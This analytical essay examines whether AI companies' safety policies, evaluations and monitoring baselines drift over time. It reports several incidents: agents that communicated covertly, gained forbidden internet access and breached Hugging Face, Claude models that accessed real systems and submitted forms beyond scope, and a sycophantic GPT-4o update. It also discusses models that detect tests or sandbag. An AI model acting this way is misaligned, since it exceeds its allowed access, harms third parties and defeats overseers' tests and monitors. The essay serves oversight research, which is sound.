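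The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many uses, including hiring, providers carry out this assessment themselves.

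Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 exempts changes the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This exemption resembles the FDA's change control plans, but where providers assess themselves, no regulator has to approve the list of changes first.

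The AI Act compares a modified system mainly with legal requirements and the original assessment, rather than with the previous version. This should make gradual drift harder. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure, so a provider has some room to decide that a slightly lower score is still appropriate. The Act's definition of "substantial modification" also concerns a single change, with no rule for adding up small ones. The Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which could add such a rule.

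Once a system is released, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyze data on its performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies. Providers must keep the technical documentation, which includes test reports, for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator should therefore be able to find the original results, even if the provider's monitor now uses a newer baseline.

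As adopted, the Act applied these rules to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the two dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

### How often do organizations reset their baselines?

The cloud companies' guides explain how to replace a baseline but give no figures on how often customers do it. AWS lets customers skip the check and register a new baseline after a violation, which they might do rarely or routinely. Their pipeline settings and run histories would show which, but outsiders cannot normally see them.

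Updates to medical devices should be easier to track from public records. The FDA recommends that manufacturers who make changes under a plan update the labelling to describe the changes and the device's current performance. A researcher could use these labels to count updates, but the count would not show how often baselines move, because a company can either update a device or reset its monitor without doing the other.

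It is also unclear from the permission settings who makes the decision. An Azure Contributor might be a junior engineer acting alone or someone carrying out a risk committee's decision.

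## What do the leading AI companies compare each new model with?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to develop and release. The companies write and revise these policies themselves, so they also choose the reference points. By contrast, the FDA has to authorize a medical manufacturer's plan for updates.

An absolute judgement compares a model with a stated capability or harm, such as the ability to help a science graduate make a biological weapon. A relative judgement compares it with something outside the policy, such as an earlier model, a past rate of progress or a rival's product. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), and accounts of OpenAI's rules in Fortune (2025) and Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows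 Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

| Company | Question | Compared with | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could a model help create new chemical or biological weapons? | The work of top specialists, in a world with "the best AI models as of 2023" | Absolute |
| Anthropic | Does a newly released model need its own risk analysis? | Every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed | Relative |
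| Anthropic | Has AI dramatically sped up AI progress? | The pace before AI contributed much to research | Relative |
| Anthropic | Can it go ahead when AI risk across the industry is high? | Risks from other companies' systems | Partly relative |
| OpenAI | Must it monitor a model's training? | A named model, Sol | Relative |
| OpenAI | May it relax a requirement? | What a rival has released | Relative |
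| Google DeepMind | Does a model need extra safeguards? | Stated capability levels | Absolute |

Anthropic's threshold, in the first row, is a model that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would "otherwise" have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the AI models of 2023. Without that fixed date, Anthropic could compare each model with last year's, and each would seem to add only a little.

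The rule in the second row limits creep because it compares a new model with those Anthropic has already analyzed, rather than with the previous release. Anthropic has to analyze a new public model separately if it is "significantly more capable" than all of them. Suppose a significant gain is 10 points on some scale, and each of three releases after the last analyzed model adds 4. None is significantly better than its predecessor, but the third is 12 points above the last analyzed model, so it needs an analysis. The policy does not define "significantly", so Anthropic decides how large the gain must be.

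Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also cites experience with earlier models as one of four reasons to think that the company's current models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) The other reasons concern experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Past experience would be a weak argument by itself because models could change suddenly as they grow, a possibility the report lists among its limitations.

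Absolute thresholds can be hard to apply too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 policy, calls the policy's "High" threshold for hacking ability "pretty vague" and objects that a model could help human hackers enormously before it automated their work.

### Tests that become too easy

A test stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the top. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that this has happened to the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability.

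Suppose a company's three successive models score 70, 95 and 98 percent on a test. The company then switches to a harder test, and its fourth model scores 40 percent. These scores do not show how much the fourth model improved on the third. To find out, the company has to run the third model on the new test too. A score of 35 percent would suggest a small improvement, and 10 percent a large one.

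Anthropic's policy allows for such replacements. Until October 2024, it relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic then began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, because its most accurate tests were changing too often for its board to approve them beforehand. This is sensible, since obsolete tests don't protect anyone, but outsiders can no longer follow one score from model to model and have to judge a new argument each time.

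One way to connect old tests with new ones is to combine their results on a single scale. Anthropic does this with its own version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's version in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's main analysis found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). With other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the distances between models on the index are very uncertain.

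Two weeks later, METR's update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023 and has kept a public changelog of its revisions.

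| Version | Date | Some of the changes | Anthropic's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | Full assessment after six months of improvements to a model instead of three; new threshold for AI research ability | Frequent tests had crowded out thorough ones; AI research could outpace safety work | Mixed |
| 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | Extra weapons threshold; no promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not come in neat levels | Mixed |
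| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | No unconditional promise to meet the full safety standard; regular risk reports | One company cannot make the industry safe | Looser promise, more disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | Reworded AI research threshold | To reflect the original intent better | Unclear |
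| 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | Oversight trust can request external reviews | None in the changelog | Stricter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Reworded threshold for new weapons | To follow the threat more closely | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | Reworded AI research threshold again; fewer staff see the full risk report; Anthropic must disclose redactions | The threshold was hard to define; some information was too sensitive to share widely | Mixed |

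Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the largest change. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promised to do the latter alone.

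Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, it said, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", but it gave up the promise because it expected the situation to arise.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the original idea, says the promises were meant as "forcing functions". If a company has said that a certain model is unsafe without certain protections, its staff have a reason to build those protections quickly. Anthropic wants its new public roadmap of safety goals to create the same pressure. The company can revise those goals, but says it will try not to make them easier simply because it has failed to meet them.

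Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping promises nobody will follow. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that the new reports still depend largely on Anthropic's account of itself. An unworkable promise does little good, but if a company removes a promise before testing it, nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

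Anthropic has disclosed things in its reports that it could have left out. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in a classifier (a filter that screens for dangerous use) that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anyone who had compared a new model with the earlier rating would have used a baseline that was wrong from the start. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the critic who had objected to the broken promises found the August report more forthcoming than expected.

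### What counts as twice as fast?

The AI research threshold is an example of how much wording can matter. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider it met if the company observes or expects progress at double the old rate, and it is plausible that automation is a substantial cause of that progress and will speed it up further.

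Anthropic uses "double" to mean two years of normal progress in one. In its example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the yearly gain is 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient.

Anthropic compares the current rate with a fixed reference, the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. If it compared each year with the previous one, a permanent doubling would show up only once, and a year later the faster pace would look normal.

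But the July revision also excludes some cases in which AI contributes a great deal. Suppose other sources of progress decline, so that progress without AI would fall to half the old rate, and AI restores the old rate. AI has doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. This is reasonable if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, though it makes the threshold a poor measure of how much the company depends on AI.

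The wording affects when Anthropic must get an external review. Anthropic calls a model past this threshold "highly capable", and it must get a review if a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information.

According to the public version of the August report, AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

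The August report therefore understated the acceleration, mainly by presenting an uncertain estimate near the threshold as clearly below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had made a related objection to the previous risk report, that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate the research.

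Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

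METR's comparison also differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on average and 12 a year in their best sustained stretch, and now gain 20. They are improving at twice the average rate but only 1.67 times the best rate. METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

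Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the threshold had been crossed anyway. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that Anthropic had just told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The August report covered older models, so the filing does not prove that its "not yet" was false, but that statement was out of date within three months.

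Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's review of that section of the August report, drew on even less evidence, relying only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing from it.

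### When a rival goes first

OpenAI revised its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The change for "high risk" models may be smaller than it sounds, since good safeguards could bring the remaining risk down to medium.

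The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. This clause is not evidence that OpenAI has made such an adjustment.

How much the condition protects people depends on the baseline the company uses. If it measures risk from just after the rival's release, it leaves out the risk the rival has already added, and a small further increase might seem negligible. But if ten more companies each add a tenth as much risk as the first, the total increase doubles.

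Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning "marginal risk analysis", because it considers what a company adds to risks that exist anyway. Its policy allows such reasoning but requires Anthropic to report the absolute risk as well. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the oversight trust must both approve the risk report.

Competitors can also raise the standard. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. This promise is easy to escape because one careless competitor is enough to make it inapplicable. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has a clear lead and lacks a strong safety argument of its own. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant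 effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions apply.

### Rules that became stricter

OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Virtualization Review reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

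On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a newer model, might have "Critical" hacking abilities, and extended the requirement to everything Astra did with tools. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stronger security requirements. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

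The rule uses Sol as a fixed point of comparison, so it covers more of OpenAI's models as they improve. If it covered only models more capable than the latest release, each release would raise the threshold for monitoring. OpenAI will still need a way to compare new models with Sol after today's tests have become too easy.

The rest of OpenAI's policy is less settled. On 28 May OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company announced less than three months later that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fit its systems and needed rewriting.

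Google DeepMind also raised one of its requirements. Its April 2026 framework, the fourth version since May 2024, calls for stronger security against misuse, including measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. Anthropic had lowered its own requirement on insiders a year earlier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher security standard but criticizes Google DeepMind for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

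### Models that recognize tests

All these comparisons become less reliable if a model can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". In its August report, Anthropic argues that the risk from misalignment is low, but acknowledges as a limitation of that argument that models' awareness of testing may be "more prevalent than we believe".

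Suppose two models always behave well when they recognize a test. The older model misbehaves in 4 percent of other situations and recognizes 10 percent of tests, so testers see it misbehave 3.6 percent of the time. The newer model misbehaves in 6 percent of other situations but recognizes half the tests, so testers see it misbehave only 3 percent of the time. The newer model looks safer, although it misbehaves 50 percent more often in real use.

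If both models recognized the same share of tests, both would look safer than they are, but the comparison would still rank them correctly. The comparison becomes misleading when the newer model recognizes a larger share than the older one. Testers could correct for this if they knew the share, but their estimates may be rough. If they knew only that the newer model recognized between 40 and 60 percent of tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could be anywhere from 5 to 7.5 percent.

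Tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a model might deliberately do badly on them. Researchers call this sandbagging, and the August report includes it among the threats to be assessed. A sandbagging model could appear no more capable than the last one Anthropic analyzed, and so seem not to need its own analysis.

Keeping the same tests for years makes scores easier to compare, but it gives developers more time to train models, perhaps by accident, on text that describes those tests. New tests may be harder for models to recognize as tests. A company can run its old model on the new tests to connect the two sets of scores, but the old and new models may still differ in how often they recognize that they are being tested.

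## How well do the two accounts fit organizations that re-baseline AI monitoring?

AI companies choose what to compare each new model with, and their staff decide what to do when a monitor raises an alarm. Several writers argue that the companies and their staff are making these decisions much as NASA did. Published accounts of recent incidents partly support this argument. They show warnings getting lost between teams, but rarely show the central step in Vaughan's account, in which reviewers use their acceptance of one warning to justify accepting the next.

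### The case for a fit

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from research on organizational failure and look for each in AI development. They discuss two disasters besides Challenger. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had got used to handling minor faults with informal workarounds, and when a valve stuck open in 1979, they misread the state of the reactor. Boeing, under pressure from a new Airbus, added software to its 737 MAX that could push the nose down in rare conditions. It then expanded the software's authority in steps, judging each change acceptable, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

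| Mechanism | How it works | Barkett and colleagues' parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People who urge caution have to prove there is a danger | Competition between companies and between countries makes safety tests look like delays |
| False assurance from prior success | People treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety | A model passes its tests and causes no incident, so the company trusts both the model and the tests |
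| Structural secrecy | Division of labour and reporting lines keep information from those who need it | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators grow too close to the organizations they regulate | Companies define, run and enforce their own tests |

Vaughan found schedule pressure, false reassurance and structural secrecy together at NASA, where outside safety reviewers also relied on the agency's own engineers. Barkett and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they argue that AI companies are worse placed than their predecessors because mechanisms that appeared one at a time in the historical cases now appear together. The fourth mechanism, the loss of independent oversight, fits AI awkwardly because oversight can only lose independence it once had, and Barkett and colleagues describe AI governance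 as "embryonic".

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already applied Vaughan's term to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He is mainly concerned with agents, models that can take actions such as running commands or changing files. He argues that language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has planted instructions in the text they read (prompt injection), so software should check a model's output before acting on it. He sees companies relaxing these checks, or dropping human review, because "it worked last time", until "temporary" shortcuts become the new baseline.

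In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) quotes Rehberger's claim that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm.

Rehberger's best evidence is that vendors warn customers that an agent might make mistakes or even compromise their computer, and sell it anyway. This looks more like Vaughan's account than Pauly's, because the vendors know about the problem and accept it. But Rehberger does not follow any one company's decisions over time, so a vendor might have accepted the same risk from the start rather than grown more tolerant of it.

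### What the analogy cannot show yet

Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun". They write that the full record of this kind of drift exists only after the failure it predicts. Safety researchers have left the leading companies, and the companies have revised their policies, but both facts are also consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. An engineer can measure a burned O-ring, but people often can't tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign or normal. AI companies also employ safety teams and publish research on these dangers, so they are more aware of the dangers than NASA or Boeing were. Barkett and colleagues think awareness is not enough if the organization's structure stays the same, but concede that this is hard to verify.

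They are less cautious about the evidence from other industries. They cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues as finding consistent evidence of these mechanisms in every sector it examined, but that review had little primary data to draw on.

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that could distinguish learning from normalization of deviance. If companies are learning, their policy revisions should follow new safety findings, and they should refine or strengthen their thresholds. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitors' moves, the language should become more permissive, and clauses about competitors should become more entrenched. Researchers could compare the results with what former employees have said publicly.

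Timing alone won't show whether a rival's release prompted a revision. If rivals release an important model every month, every revision will come within a month of a release, whatever its cause. Researchers would also have to look at the direction of each change and the reasons given for it, which the companies write themselves.

Revisions made just after an incident are also a poor guide to drift, and those made in quiet periods would be more revealing. NASA tightened its rules after Challenger, but later managers undid many of the reforms.

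For monitoring, the bigger problem is that the test relies on published policies. A company could leave its policy unchanged for a year while its engineers reset an alarm threshold after every update, and nobody outside the company would see the resets.

### April 2025: an update that felt "slightly off"

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a bad update to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year. For these updates, its developers often tested many small adjustments separately and then tested them combined.

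The update that reached all users on 25 April made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

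The model had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no release test for it. It released the model because the users' reactions were positive. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

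Like Boisjoly on the night before the Challenger launch, the testers had a doubt they could not quantify, and the people who disagreed with them had numbers. In that respect, the episode supports Barkett and colleagues' point about the burden of proof.

It does not show normalization of deviance, because OpenAI's account does not mention any earlier release in which reviewers had accepted the same fault. OpenAI's written principles discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it that could block a release. An organization can have this kind of blind spot without any drift.

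The quick reversal also counts against shifting baseline syndrome, because users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. Fewer people might have noticed the same change if it had been spread over five updates. OpenAI called the restored version "more balanced" than the bad update, but that comparison does not show whether the restored version was more sycophantic than the first GPT-4o.

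### Summer 2026: a warning that did not reach the next team

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face left a much fuller record of what staff knew and when. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the 27 June alert, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes based on OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened inside OpenAI |
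|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent communicating in a way it should not have, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents' activity and decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opened an incident, and evaluations resumed once it had made repairs |
| 19 July | Another alert led staff to start stopping evaluations |
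| 20 July | Investigators connected the activity with the break-in |

According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response in early July did not know that agents had set up a way to communicate, or how much this mattered. Another team at the company had seen signs of it nearly six weeks earlier. This is a clear case of structural secrecy, since OpenAI does not suggest that anyone hid the information.

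The decision of 27 June comes closest to Vaughan's cycle. Staff received a warning, looked into it and let the work continue. To complete the cycle, later reviewers would have had to cite that decision as a reason to carry on, and neither account reports that they did. The July response looks more like NASA's handling of the foam loss on STS-7, when managers closed the anomaly after workers had repaired the tiles. OpenAI's team repaired the damage and also closed one route the agents had used, but it did not recognize the wider pattern, and by 8 July agents had internet access again.

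OpenAI had a settled standard to depart from, since it had not enabled internet access for many of the environments in which it trained these models. That standard was about as plain as NASA's original expectation that hot gas would not touch the O-rings. OpenAI already used a system that reads models' written reasoning to monitor many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it had not extended this monitoring to these evaluations. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

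Shifting baseline syndrome explains little here, because less than two months separated the first sighting from the final alert. One finding does resemble it. OpenAI later used improved monitors to review an earlier training run, and found that unauthorized communication and attempts to probe the system had become more common during the run. No one had been tracking the trend, so no one had forgotten a better starting point. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may detect the trend more easily than anyone could have at the time.

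### October 2026: Anthropic turns off internet access

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner's test environment had been open to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces these incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It adds that Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with each model. The parallel with the O-rings is uncomfortable because the company had recorded a problem, released the models, and then met the problem again in a more serious form. But describing a fault in a system card is different from using it as a precedent, and Anthropic has not published enough of its reasoning behind each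 release to show whether reviewers did that.

Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left the flaws in place for longer. These dismissals could reflect normalization, or just too many false alarms. If nine out of ten warnings are false, a reviewer who dismisses them all will be right 90 percent of the time but miss every real fault.

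Anthropic then published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one type of case, it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic called the real-world impact "minimal" and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

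A NASA reviewer might have reasoned in the same way, approving the next flight because the latest burn was shallower than an earlier one. Anthropic instead cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), from a Korean developers' forum, the access was to stay off until Anthropic had confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

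The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also became stricter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. In nine of 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

Both changes count against normalization of deviance, which predicts that people will carry on as before after a minor incident. But they came in a year of highly publicized failures, when a minor incident was likely to get a strong response. A better test will be whether Anthropic restores access because its new safeguards work or because a few uneventful months have made the restriction seem unnecessary.

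### Applying the five checks

The three episodes show how these companies treat warnings. They are only indirect evidence about resetting monitoring baselines, because none of them began with a reset. The table applies the five checks that distinguish normalization of deviance from shifting baseline syndrome.

| Check | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's evaluations, summer 2026 | Anthropic's evaluations, October 2026 |
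|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone decide to accept a result outside the limit? | OpenAI approved the release despite doubts, but had no measured limit | Yes, on 27 June | No, Anthropic cut off access |
| Did the reasons rely on an earlier acceptance? | No, on tests and users' reactions | Not known | No sign of it |
| Who last changed the limit? | Nobody | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported | Anthropic, which made it stricter |
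| Could the approvers state the original limit? | They had a written principle but no figure | Probably, because the rule was simple | Not known |
| Did the original figures change anyone's mind? | No, users' complaints and other early signs did | No, the break-in did | Not known |

Only the summer episode clearly passes the first check for normalization of deviance, and nothing published shows that any of the episodes passes the second. The second check matters most because haste or ignorance can explain a single bad decision, whereas Vaughan's process requires a chain of precedents. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing the reasons its on-call staff gave on 27 June.

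For an actual reset, the answers depend on how the monitor gets its baseline. If an engineer replaces the baseline by hand after an update, the system should have a record of who did it and when, which satisfies the first and third checks for normalization of deviance. The second depends on whether the engineer's reason is a finding about the model, such as "The new model writes longer replies, and we checked that this explains the extra flags," or a precedent, such as "The rise is about the same as last time."

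When a monitor uses a rolling reference period, the baseline moves without anyone moving it or approving the change, and staff who joined recently may never have seen the first figures. This is close to shifting baseline syndrome, except that the reference point shifts because of a software setting rather than human memory. The same company could therefore have both normalization of deviance and shifting baselines, on different monitors.

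The fourth and fifth checks need access to staff. An investigator could ask each approver what the flag rate was at launch, then show them the real figure. No one has published such an exercise for an AI company.

### How an updated model differs from a shuttle part

The boosters' joint design stayed much the same from flight to flight, so each safe launch was some evidence about the next one. An update changes the thing being monitored. If the chance of a serious failure is $p$ on each independent task, the chance of no failures in $n$ tasks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

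$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A million tasks without a serious failure would suggest a failure rate below about 3 in a million, while the shuttle's 24 safe flights could only suggest a rate below about 12 percent. AI companies can therefore gather much better evidence than NASA had, but that evidence comes from the old model and applies to the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike. Monitoring is supposed to test how far they do.

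This makes precedent an even worse argument for an AI company than it was for NASA, but it also gives the company a better excuse for moving the baseline. A changed model can make an old alarm threshold meaningless, whereas NASA had no new joint that might justify a new standard for erosion.

Baseline creep involves changing a standard too readily, but keeping an old one for too long can also be dangerous. Anthropic found that its security work had not covered evaluations, especially outside partners' evaluations, and OpenAI had the same gap. Part of the problem was that both companies still relied heavily on test environments being sealed, an assumption that became riskier as models got better at finding ways out.

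AI companies also have much better records than fisheries scientists. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a batch that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. The review turned up no other case as severe.

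When logs survive, a company can use them to recover an earlier state that its staff never knew about, whereas a biologist can't go back and count the fish of 1920. But a company may not check the logs it keeps. The January incident was in Anthropic's files for about seven months before anyone found it. Logs also contain only what the old model did on the old tasks, so they can't replace a working copy of that model.

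The pace of AI updates is closer to that of shuttle flights than to the generational change seen in fisheries. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, or one roughly every ten weeks. At that rate, 24 updates would take a little under five years, about as long as NASA took to fly the 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last. One engineer could easily work through the whole series. Unless staff turnover is high, people who lose track of the starting point in that time are more likely to have forgotten it, or never to have looked it up, than to belong to a new generation.

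Vaughan's account also needs an expectation that an organization can depart from. Isolation was such an expectation in OpenAI's evaluations, but many kinds of model behaviour have no agreed limit. OpenAI could not have said how much flattery was too much in April 2025, because it was not measuring flattery before release. If a company's first baseline is whatever its first model did, a later comparison can show that behaviour changed but not whether either model was acceptable.

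### Learning, or a calculated risk?

Ordinary learning explains the companies' responses quite well. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when users' ratings looked good. After the Hugging Face break-in, it began writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Both responses count as learning under Barkett and colleagues' test because they followed safety findings and made the rules stricter.

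Learning explains the failures less well, because an organization can learn from each incident and still miss the next one if it defines the lesson too narrowly. OpenAI had concluded in 2025 that it should take testers' informal doubts more seriously, but it applied that lesson to releases. The 2026 failure began in training and internal evaluations, where a team's early observation again did not stop the work.

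Another explanation is that the companies know the risks and accept them to compete. This resembles what Vaughan called amoral calculation, though it need not be amoral. Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from a coordinated way to pace AI development "as soon as possible", which implies that it considers the current pace too risky. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were pausing some training or slowing some releases, but neither was stopping. People who keep going for this reason think that stopping on their own would not help, or would hurt them too much, but they have not come to see the danger as normal.

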